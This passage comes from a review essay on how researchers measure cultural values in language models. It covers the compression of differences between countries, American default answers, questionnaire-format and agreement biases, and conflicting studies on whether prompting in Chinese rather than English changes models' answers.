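| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
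|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | .24 | .33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | .15 | .27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | .24 | .29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | .30 | .43 |

A wider spread in a model's answers across countries does not necessarily reflect better knowledge of those countries. Suppose a model tends to give higher numbers in German than in Turkish, whatever the question. If a researcher asks about Germany in German and about Turkey in Turkish, the choice of language alone will make the two countries look more different.

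To separate the two effects, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. They then measured how much of the real difference between the countries appeared in the models' estimates, where 1 means all of it. When they switched from English to each country's language, the figure rose from .21 to .36 for GPT-5.4 and from .48 to .53 for Gemini. It barely changed for Claude and fell from .35 to .28 for GPT-5. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance.

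The spread in Claude's estimates can be misleading. Its compression for the four countries was 0.41 in English and 0.80 when the question about each country was in that country's language. But it was also 0.74 when all four questions were in Turkish, so much of the extra variation appeared without matching languages to countries. Claude's estimates also reflected the real differences less well in Turkish than in English.

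People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so no difference in translation could have produced the gap between their ratings or helped a model to find it. None of the four models recovered that gap, in English or in Arabic. On the same measure, where 1 means that a model reproduced the whole difference, their scores ranged from −.02 to .10 in English and from −.19 to .06 in Arabic. A prompt in Arabic doesn't indicate which Arabic-speaking country to describe, and naming the country wasn't enough for the models to recover the gap.

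### When the prompt names no society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, which gave each model's default profile. They compared this default with the model's own estimates for each of the 90 societies and with each society's real averages from the survey.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude was closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a close second. The models were 0.11 to 0.20 points from their estimates for the United States, compared with 0.19 to 0.30 for the average of all 90 societies. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

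This wasn't because the models' profile of the United States was typical. When the researchers ranked the 90 estimated profiles by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st. So when a prompt doesn't name a society, the models' answers are close to those they give for the United States, not to a world average.

In the comparison with real people's ratings, however, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest of the 90 surveyed societies to the models' default profiles, depending on the model.

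There is good evidence that models treat an American as the default person, which also fits the default individualism scores that Luther and Brown found on Hofstede's scale. But on everyday norms, models' answers match those of real Americans only loosely, so a model can have an American default and still have an inaccurate picture of Americans.

However, the low ranks may overstate how inaccurate that picture is, because distance also depends on how strict the answers are overall. If the default answers lean strict, as the models' estimates for named societies do, they will be closer to the ratings of stricter societies even when their pattern is American.

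## How much of the profile is produced by the questionnaire?

The distance between a model and a country depends partly on how the model uses the answer scale, which can change with a question's layout even when the question's meaning stays the same. If layout has a large enough effect, a cultural profile may reflect the questionnaire more than the model.

### Three assumptions

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions that researchers usually make when they describe a model as aligned with a culture. They assume that the model's answers stay the same when only the format changes, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a country prompt reliably produces answers like those of the country's people. The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large,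 mostly at temperature 0.

To test the first assumption, the researchers took 180 questions from a collection that combines the World Values Survey with polls by the Pew Research Center, along with answers from people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. Both changes shifted the models' answers, often by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers appear to match a different country's.

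People's answers also depend on the order of the options. Khan and colleagues found that format effects in models are large compared with national differences, but they did not give both versions to people, so their result can't show whether these effects are larger in models than in people.

A second experiment tested for preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters under varying instructions. When they had to give reasons before the rating, their preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77, and their preference between indulgence and restraint by 0.49. The shift for individualism was 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance, and the shift for power distance was only 0.015.

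Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also affected the results, including those for individualism. Khan and colleagues treat this change as trivial, but it wasn't entirely, because the manager's prompt mentioned an organization "focused on improvement and progress", while the applicant's mentioned personal career aspirations. Different letters might reasonably suit the two roles.

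To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had models complete Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries, with each model playing 13 of them. They clustered the countries using all six dimensions, then again using every smaller set of dimensions. Clusters based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension clusters little better than chance. The match rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, but some of that rise was inevitable because the larger sets share most of their dimensions with the full set.

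Real national scores behaved in much the same way, so this is not unique to language models. It is a good reason not to infer a whole profile from individualism alone, for either a model or a nation.

The third test used the 180 questions again, with two prompts. One told the model to imagine being from a given country and to answer convincingly as a typical person from there. Software built the other, which included worked examples and drew on people's real answers to half of the questions. Khan and colleagues then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. The result was 6.14 for the first prompt and 1.94 for the second. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, a country's answers are closer to another country's than to those of a model playing one of its citizens.

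These ratios probably exaggerate the failure. The human figures summarize whole countries, while each model gave single answers. If half of a country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 4, the average is 2.5 and every resident is 1.5 points away from it, so a resident could fail this test too. The large difference between the two prompts also suggests that much of the failure came from how the models were asked. When Daryani and colleagues asked newer models to estimate a population's answers, naming the country removed most of the error.

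### Favourite answers

Reversing the options can change a model's answers because models favour certain positions and labels. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews an experiment with 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. GPT-3.5 chose C 32% of the time and D 20%, while an early Llama model chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. Most of the preference was for the letter itself, since removing the letters made the choices much more even.

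A model's preference for options in a certain position can look like a value if the options expressing that value usually appear there. GYROval is a test with 225 short scenarios, each offering two acceptable courses of action, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or emancipated. A check of the wording could tell the two apart in 141 scenarios, and the secular or emancipated option came second in 129 of them. A model that simply preferred second options would therefore look secular and emancipated.

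The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the answers. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed because a pilot had found no substantial effect, but the pilot's records don't include its size or the models it covered. The problem seems smaller in stronger models. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found little effect of option position in GPT-4 and Llama 3-70B, and a clearer one in ChatGPT and Llama 3-8B.

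Agreement bias is harder to detect, because it takes statements with opposite meanings. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both concern anxiety, so a person who agrees with the first should tend to reject the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such pairs to separate the trait from the bias. If F is a respondent's average answer to the direct statements, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then:

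trait = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4 on both the direct and the reversed statements about anxiety, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1. A researcher who used only the direct statements would call the model anxious, and one who used only the reversed statements would call it calm.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. In people, the average answer to items describing a trait and the average answer to items describing its opposite correlated at −.69 to −.82 across five traits, as they should. In models, they correlated at +.61 to +.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a general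 tendency to please can't explain the bias.

This also undermines a common defence of these questionnaires, that a model's answers to different items are consistent with each other. A model that always answers 4 will look perfectly consistent if all the statements point the same way, but not if half of them are reversed. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, Cronbach's alpha reached .85 to .96 when almost all the items pointed the same way, but fell to around zero or below when direct and reversed items were balanced.

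The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between models and is less informative about what they have in common. If all 56 models were equally individualist, their individualism would contribute nothing to those differences, and bias could account for nearly all of them even though the shared trait was real. On personality, however, the models' trait scores were mostly near the midpoint, which is little evidence of a strong shared character. Meyer and colleagues did not test cultural scales.

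The direction of the bias can also depend on the format. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent label. Four of the five still favoured "no" when the question became "Do you disagree…?", which reversed the meaning of that answer. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. A response bias that varies by language could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference, which complicates the dispute over Chinese and English prompts.

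### Neutral answers, refusals and free text

Some models give neutral answers whenever the format allows it. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save from death, using pairs drawn from 11 countries. When the scale included "no preference", the model chose it every time. Without that option, it favoured some nationalities over others, much as Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had found using forced choices.

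Questionnaires can mislead whether they allow neutral answers or force a choice. A neutral answer still produces a score, but it may be a habit from post-training that hides a real tendency. A forced answer may be a near-tie decided by some detail of the wording. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) warns that models' neutrality can invalidate scales designed to draw out subjective answers.

When a model refuses a question, its profile has a gap. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates of nearly 30% on standard human scales. On the Inglehart–Welzel questions, Nguyen and Ahmad found that Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, while AceGPT-7B, a model made for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best separate countries on the map,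 so a researcher who dropped them would place the model using questions that separate countries less well.

Purely as an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced AceGPT's missing answer with a middling one, which placed the model near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They also chose a new wording for the question about God, partly to avoid refusals, but it made the models' answers to that question less reliable.

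Free-text answers avoid fixed options, and they often differ from questionnaire answers. Li and colleagues found that the model Mixtral-8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 when it described how it would act in a short scenario. Didenko and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which models' answers to value questionnaires had a median correlation of .04 with their free-text responses to situations. They also cite Jared Moore and colleagues, who found relatively consistent answers across the two formats, so whether the formats disagree may depend on the questions and models.

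*LLM-GLOBE* (2024), a comparison of American and Chinese models, also got different results from the two formats and treats the free-text results as more accurate. It isn't obvious that they are. Free text is closer to how people use chatbots, but someone has to score it, and the study's free-text sample was small.

### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

Repeated runs of one model show how much chance there is in its replies, not how much a population disagrees. They add little information about the model, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows how little:

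effective answers = total answers ÷ (1 + r × (runs − 1))

The correlation r measures how alike the repeated answers to one question are, and reaches 1 when they are identical. Across the 20 models in GYROval, r was typically .985 at temperature 0. With 225 scenarios and 30 runs, a typical model gave 6,750 answers, which carry as much information as about 228 independent answers (6,750 ÷ [1 + (30 − 1) × .985]). With 100 runs, the 22,500 answers would still be equivalent to about 228. To learn more about a model, a researcher needs more questions or more wordings.

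Adding models helps only if they are really different. Didenko and colleagues found that two of their 20 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical results on all 214 scenarios with usable answers.

Treating runs as people can make a small difference look large, as with GPT-4's score on the Analysis-Holism Scale. In the data from Jin and colleagues, the model's ten runs averaged 5.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the 702 people averaged 4.87 with a standard deviation of 0.49. The gap of 0.14 can be expressed in either unit:

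0.14 ÷ 0.49 = 0.29 human standard deviations

0.14 ÷ 0.10 = 1.4 of the model's own standard deviations

The first figure means that GPT-4 would not stand out in a group of people. The second is large only because the model's answers vary so little. At temperature 0 its standard deviation was zero, so any gap would have been infinitely many of its own standard deviations.

Significance tests have the same weakness. The gap is clearly significant, at 3.8 standard errors, in a t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads, but not significant, at 0.9, in the textbook version, which assumes equal spreads. Neither version shows whether the gap is large by cultural standards, which would require comparing it with the spread between national averages. *LLM-GLOBE* found significant differences between almost all of its models on every dimension, but it collected over 36,000 multiple-choice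 answers, and with that many even trivial gaps become significant.

### Do the items measure the same thing?

All these comparisons assume that a score of 5 means the same for a model as for a person. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests made specifically for AI, describes it as necessary for any valid comparison between populations. In the usual statistical model, the answer to each item has three parts:

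answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The loading measures how strongly an item reflects the trait, and researchers estimate it from how answers to different items vary together. If the loadings differ between two groups, the same score reflects a different mixture of things in each group. If only the baselines differ, one group can score higher without having more of the trait.

On the Analysis-Holism Scale, people who believe that everything is connected are also expected to accept contradictions more readily. If those two beliefs were unrelated in models, averaging the scores for them would produce a number that doesn't correspond to anything in people.

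Most tests of invariance in models have used personality questionnaires, with poor results. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that factor loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from human ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* describes another 2023 study, in which three models tended to agree with opposite statements, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers did not group into the five human traits. The positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found between opposite statements are an even more basic failure, because those correlations should be negative.

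The evidence on cultural scales is more limited. Li and colleagues gave nine models a 27-item questionnaire covering nine aspects of culture, including assertiveness and two kinds of collectivism. The models answered items on the same aspect consistently in some cases but not in others, even though this consistency is a weaker requirement than invariance.

Many human comparisons would also fail a strict test of invariance. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the World Values Survey's index of emancipative values, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and voice, is not invariant across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, argues that the requirement is too strict, while other researchers maintain that ignoring it distorts conclusions. Failing the test therefore doesn't make a comparison worthless, but a positive correlation between opposite statements is a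 much worse failure than loadings that differ somewhat.

A related problem arises when researchers use a model to measure. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) tested AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model, on deciding whether 748 online comments expressed a moral concern with authority. The human coders had followed a definition that required a stance towards obedience, order or a holder of power. When AMALIA was given the whole definition at once, with instructions in Portuguese, it agreed with the coders fairly well, scoring .71 on an index with a maximum of 1. Llama 3.3-70B scored .77 and GPT-OSS-120B .75.

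Pita then split the definition into yes/no questions, such as whether the comment judged the conduct of someone in power, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. GPT-OSS still scored .73, but AMALIA fell to .36. Pita concludes that about half of AMALIA's performance can't be attributed to the definition and probably came from surface cues such as general moral outrage. AMALIA's score may instead have fallen because a small model is bad at answering the separate questions.

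The study covers only one concept and one set of comments, but the same doubt applies to cultural studies that used GPT-4 to sort "I am" statements or GPT-4o to classify image captions. A model can agree with human coders on some examples without applying the intended distinction to the rest.

### The case for consistency

Some models do answer consistently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality scores were stable when the instructions, wording, language, option labels and option order changed. Meyer and colleagues found that the bias averaged 0.23 in the ten proprietary models, about half the 0.48 in the open ones but still well above the average person's 0.09.

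In GYROval, the ranking of models stayed largely the same even when their scores changed. On average, models chose the secular or emancipated option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% when acting for a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles on both value axes. Models in the middle of the ranking were less stable, and some moved 9 to 14 places out of 20. Rankings were also more consistent than chance across topics, temperatures, and the English and Russian versions.

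However, a fixed preference for the second option would also produce a stable ranking, because each model would keep that preference in every role. Consistency rules out random answering, but it doesn't show that the answers reflect values.

Larger models are not necessarily more consistent either. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread across repeated runs to the spread across 30 wordings, then compared the total with the spread between models. The total was larger in 49 of 117 cases, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but none for the small Qwen2.5-3B.

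This ratio is a better argument against ranking models than against a shared Western lean. If every model gave nearly the same typically Swedish answers, the models would barely differ from each other, so the ratio would be very large despite the shared lean.

A pattern that appears in very different tasks is harder to attribute to the questionnaire. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write questions as people from 18 countries. They compared the style of these questions with real ones from Yahoo! Answers. The task had no answer options or statements to agree with, but the models' style was still closest to that of people in Western countries. The models' questions also varied too little between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.029 compared with 0.0785 for people.

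That is a ratio of 0.37, not far below the compression of 0.43 to 0.49 that Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms. The support is only partial, because the models' rankings of favourite topics showed no regional pattern. Machine translation of the non-English questions may also have affected the comparison of style.

### Which earlier findings hold up?

The broad lean towards self-expression on the Inglehart–Welzel map is fairly robust, since friendly or combative instructions on average pushed Nguyen and Ahmad's models further in that direction. Exact positions on the map are unreliable, because a change of tone can move a model many times as far as the tiny distance between GPT-4o and Finland.

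Comparing a model's answers with each other is also more robust than comparing them with published scores. If a model tends to choose high numbers both by default and when playing an American, that tendency largely cancels out. This supports the finding that models' default answers on Hofstede's survey and on everyday norms resemble how they portray Americans. A fixed tendency also can't easily explain why models compress the differences between societies, because it would raise or lower every society's score together. Eriksson and colleagues also found this compression with several question formats.

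The individualism questionnaires are weaker evidence, because agreement bias could explain many of the high scores. The gaps of a few points between Chinese and American models are too small to interpret without balanced items and several wordings. GPT-4's score on the Analysis-Holism Scale is weak evidence too, so the main evidence that GPT-4 thinks holistically is the triad task, which had no matching human norm.

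## Does asking in Chinese instead of English change the answers?

Some bilingual people answer the same psychological test differently depending on the language they take it in. If language models do this too, the Western lean that researchers have mostly measured in English could be just one of a model's profiles. Three studies have tested this in detail by comparing Chinese with English, and their results conflict.

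### Bilingual people

In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (2004), Ji, Zhang and Nisbett gave the triad task to students who spoke both Chinese and English. Each student saw ten sets of three words in one of the two languages. The score was the number of relational pairs minus the number of categorical ones, so it could range from −10 to 10.

| Students | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
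| Mainland Chinese in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Mainland Chinese in the US | 4.64 | −0.73 |
| Hong Kong Chinese in the US | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore Chinese in the US | 1.38 | −0.38 |

Mainland students gave more relational answers in Chinese than in English, by about 0.4 standard deviations in Beijing and much more in the United States. The gaps for Hong Kong and Singapore were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, partly because only 21 students came from Singapore. A second, more decisive experiment tested 116 students in both languages about two weeks apart and found a clear shift in Beijing and none in Hong Kong.

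Ji and colleagues think the explanation is how the students learned English. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore start in kindergarten and use both languages every day, so they may form one set of associations for both. Mainland students learn English later, mostly in class, and may form a separate set for each language. The structure of the languages can't be the cause, since it is the same for all the groups. No Chinese group showed the European Americans' clear preference for categories, even when tested in English.

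Across many such studies, the effect is small. *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, a dissertation that combines results from 6,693 people, puts the average shift towards the culture of the language at 0.27 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen answer in the East Asian language would be more typically East Asian than a randomly chosen English one about 58% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if language made no difference.

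The idea that people switch between cultural "frames" also rests on experiments with pictures. In 1997, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues showed Hong Kong students either Chinese icons, such as the Great Wall, or American ones, such as Mickey Mouse. The students then saw one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated whether it was leading the others or fleeing from them. Those who had seen American icons leaned more towards "leading", which attributes the fish's behaviour to the fish itself. The averages were 7.22 and 6.28 on a 12-point scale. A 2000 paper by Hong and colleagues is now a standard reference for frame switching.

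The picture effect may no longer exist, at least in Hong Kong. *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) reports six experiments there with 2,671 people, none of which reproduced the effect. In the first experiment, the averages were 8.83 and 8.66. The experiments varied the pictures, not the language of testing, so they don't contradict the results from Beijing. But they make frame switching a less reliable model for what a chatbot might do.

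In people, too, some parts of the profile seem to shift more than others. Oyserman and Lee (2008) combined the results of experiments that used cues to bring individualism or collectivism to mind. The cues had moderate effects on thinking and on how people relate to others, but small effects on values and self-concept.

It's unclear which bilinguals a language model should resemble. A model learns Chinese and English together in training, somewhat as a child in Hong Kong does, but separate communities wrote much of the text it learns from in the two languages.

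### Separating a new profile from a surface change

A model's answers can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to culture. A translation may change the meaning of a question, or the model may tend to choose higher numbers in one language. A real change of profile should therefore go in the direction that research on people predicts and appear on several measures of the same trait. It should also persist when the questions are reworded or retranslated, and appear when the model makes choices or solves problems as well as when it rates statements.

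*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports that language models on average favoured humans over AI on emotional perceptiveness when prompted in English, but not in Chinese. Translation may account for some of this difference, because the Chinese phrase meant consideration for others rather than sensitivity to emotions. But there was also a smaller language difference for intrinsic worth, where a check had found the translation equivalent, so wording does not explain all the differences.

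Differences in how a model uses the scale are easier to remove, if the test measures both sides of a contrast:

shift = (collectivist − individualist score in Chinese) − (collectivist − individualist score in English)

Suppose a model rates every statement 4 in English and 5 in Chinese. Its collectivism and individualism scores both rise by one point, so the difference between them does not change. A researcher who used only the collectivism scale would report that the model is more collectivist in Chinese.

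### GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5

The main evidence that the profile changes with language comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025). Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 on seven measures, 100 times in each language, starting a new session each time. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English.

Four of the measures covered social orientation, meaning whether a person puts the self or the group first. Three were questionnaires about collectivism. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives "I respect decisions made by my group" as a sample statement. In the fourth, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues. When asked in Chinese, they chose pairs that overlapped more, which indicates a more interdependent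 self.

The other three measures tested thinking style. In the first, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality or the situation had caused it (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). They gave the situation more weight in Chinese than in English.

The next task used arguments that are logically valid but have absurd conclusions. For example, if all things made of plants are healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, then cigarettes are healthy. The models accepted these arguments as logical more often in English than in Chinese. In the last task, the models estimated the probability of changes, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults, and gave higher probabilities in Chinese.

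Lu and colleagues also found that, in Chinese, the models more often wrote that the answer depends on the situation, or gave a range instead of one number. This could reflect the greater tolerance of ambiguity that psychologists associate with holistic thinking. It could also mean that the models were less likely to follow the instruction to give a single number when asked in Chinese.

This is good evidence by the standards above because the shift goes in the predicted direction on several measures and appears in tasks as well as ratings. The questionnaires are the weakest part because their sample statements favour the group, so a stronger tendency to agree in Chinese would raise the scores. That tendency can't as easily explain the choice of circles or the judgments about syllogisms.

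The size of the effects is harder to judge. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards come from research on people, who vary much more than a model's repeated runs do, so even a small gap between languages can count as large.

### Choosing a slogan

A further experiment shows that the differences can affect practical advice. Lu and colleagues asked GPT to advise on advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. For insurance, GPT favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in English and a slogan beginning "Your family's future, your promise" when asked in Chinese.

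The language of the prompt could also change the answer by giving a clue about the customer, without changing the model's own profile. Someone who asks in Chinese for help with a slogan probably wants to sell insurance to Chinese speakers, so a marketing consultant might also recommend the family slogan. Naming the same market in both the Chinese and English prompts would help to separate the two explanations.

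The researchers also added a country prompt in English, "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like those to Chinese prompts. So the model did not need Chinese text to produce these answers. A Chinese prompt may work as a weaker country prompt by suggesting that a Chinese person is asking.

But the two kinds of prompt don't always have the same effect. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o rated how depressed a person was from a description. The ratings were lower in Chinese (66.70) than in English (68.22), but higher when the person was a Chinese speaker in China (68.63) than when they were an English speaker in the United States (66.30). Switching to Chinese also made GPT-4o less likely to recommend a therapist (the rating fell from 81.20 to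 72.27), while the person's background made no significant difference. The cultural cue described the person, not the model's role, so the experiment doesn't directly test the country prompt, but it suggests that Chinese text can change an answer without simply acting as a cue for Chinese culture.

### A reply with eight newer models

The linguist Kun Sun and his colleague Rong Wang challenged these findings in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. They objected that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. They also complained that Lu's team had not released the items or prompts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had seen the questions in training.

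Their own study tested four American and four Chinese models, with 30 to 60 items in each of four main experiments. Prompt language made no significant difference in any experiment when results were averaged over the models. The numbers below are Chinese scores minus English scores for the three experiments that used ratings.

| Model | Will things improve? (0 to 1) | Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | Will a relationship change? (1 to 7) |
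|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.008 | −0.183 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.010 | 0.033 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.005 | −0.025 | −0.10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.008 | −0.175 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.025 | −0.008 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.015 | 0.567 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.30 |

Most of these differences are tiny, and the models don't all move in the same direction. In the last column, four went up and four went down. This weakens the claim that asking in Chinese makes language models in general more holistic.

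Prompt language probably did change some models' answers, but averaging the models together cancelled the changes out. Seven of the 24 differences are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Those seven come from GPT-4.1, ERNIE, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

The fourth experiment used syllogisms and found no language effect. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same verdict in both languages 87% to 93% of the time. It is unclear what the experiment measured, so this may not be a real failure to replicate. Sun and Wang describe the items first as arguments that fit or conflict with collectivist values, and later as questions of knowledge and reasoning. They report average accuracy of 40% and 34% on the two kinds of items, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions.

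### Does the reply test the same thing?

The reply provides little evidence about interdependence. Three of the original measures were collectivism questionnaires, but Sun and Wang replaced them with the first experiment in the table, in which the model estimates how likely a situation is to improve. One example is a conflict between two people. The model's estimate says little about collectivism, because a committed collectivist could also expect the relationship not to improve.

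The circles task was the only close match to the original tests of social orientation. It had four items, including one from the original study, and only ERNIE's choices differed between Chinese and English. This agrees with the original result for ERNIE but not for GPT.

The attribution experiment has a different problem. Its prompts in both languages included an instruction to answer as an "average Chinese person". In the original study, a similar instruction in English made the answers resemble those to Chinese prompts. If that finding is right, the instruction would remove most of the gap the experiment was meant to detect.

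Sun and Wang also ran a second set of prompts without a role or cultural framing, and report that the change made no significant difference. This weakens the objection, but their detailed results come from the first set.

A sample prompt in the paper contains further instructions that could hide a cultural difference. The model was supposed to assume nothing about personality or the environment beyond what the scenario stated, and to give a neutral 4 where details were missing. But attribution tasks depend on people filling in such details. For example, someone who reads that a colleague was late must guess whether he is careless or the trains were delayed. A model that followed the instructions would have little room to favor either explanation.

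The prompt also included a worked example with a score of 0.7. If the same example appeared in both languages, it could have pulled both sets of answers towards 0.7.

Other features of the studies are less likely to explain the conflict. Both used temperature 0, according to Sun and Wang. The reply required a short reason for every answer, and Khan and colleagues found that asking for reasons before a rating can change the rating. But in the sample format the score came before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the score.

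The models were also newer, and GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 may respond less to prompt language than GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 did. Because the models, items and instructions all changed at once, the reply can't show which change shrank the effect.

### Eight tasks in two languages

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on a wider range of tasks. For the two drawing tasks, they used image generators from the same companies, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0. They set the temperature to 1 to capture the variety in the models' replies.

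Besides thinking style, they tested ideal emotions. In earlier research, Americans wanted to feel excitement and other energetic (high-arousal) positive emotions more than East Asians did, while East Asians valued calm (low-arousal) ones more.

The table shows averages by prompt language and by the country where the model was built. The last column shows which group scores higher in research on people.

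| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Chinese models | American models | Higher in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in drawn landscapes | 10.71 | 8.91 | 8.10 | 11.53 | East Asians |
| Height of horizon (pixels) | 523 | 530 | 520 | 533 | East Asians |
| Background objects in scene descriptions | 10.06 | 10.90 | 12.31 | 8.66 | East Asians |
| Blaming an individual | 4.68 | 4.74 | 4.75 | 4.67 | Americans |
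| Blaming a group | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.17 | 2.81 | East Asians |
| Relational minus categorical pairs | 7.10 | 7.04 | 6.04 | 8.10 | East Asians |
| Ideal high-arousal emotions | 4.12 | 4.52 | 4.65 | 4.00 | Americans |
| Ideal low-arousal emotions | 4.72 | 4.93 | higher | lower | East Asians |
| High-arousal words for an ideal state | 0.44 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 0.06 | Americans |
| Low-arousal words for an ideal state | 1.90 | 2.83 | higher | lower | East Asians |

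Switching from English to Chinese produced the expected difference on five of the ten measures and the opposite difference on three. The other two, horizon height and categorization, showed no significant difference. Hu and colleagues' best evidence for a cultural effect came from attribution, because blame shifted from the individual to the group in Chinese. But the shifts were only 0.06 and 0.12 on a seven-point scale, and the effect on individual blame came from ERNIE alone, as GPT-4o showed no significant change.

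The translation may have contributed. In the English story, a worker called "Z" at a company consistently shows up late. In the Chinese one, a worker with an ordinary Chinese name, Xiao Li, is often late for meetings at a *danwei*, or work unit. Readers in any language might judge a named colleague who is late for meetings differently from an anonymous one who is late for work.

When describing scenes, the models mentioned more background objects in English than in Chinese, even though East Asians usually notice more of the background. Hu and colleagues suggest that models write more when prompted in English. If so, the number of objects is a poor measure of attention, since longer descriptions tend to mention more objects.

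For the image tasks, the models that scored the results also received their instructions in the language of the original prompt, Chinese or English. Part of the difference in the number of objects in the landscapes could therefore come from how the scoring models counted. The researchers did not check the scores against human ratings.

### Opposite shifts in categorization

The flat result for categorization hides large changes in both models. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, so it became less relational in Chinese, contrary to what happens in mainland students. Since the averages of the two models were 7.10 and 7.04, GPT-4o's scores must have been about:

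Chinese: 2 × 7.10 − 5.30 = 8.90

English: 2 × 7.04 − 6.78 = 7.30

GPT-4o's answers were about 1.6 points more relational in Chinese than in English. Ji and colleagues found the same difference among students in Beijing, although they used different triads and the match in size may be a coincidence. ERNIE's answers were less relational in Chinese, by almost as much.

The relationships between these concepts are probably not stable across languages, although Hu and colleagues took the flat average as a sign that they are. The separate scores show that categorization did change with the language. No single account of "Chinese thinking" can explain the change, because the Chinese model was the one that moved in the opposite direction from what was expected.

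### Wanting to be both excited and calm

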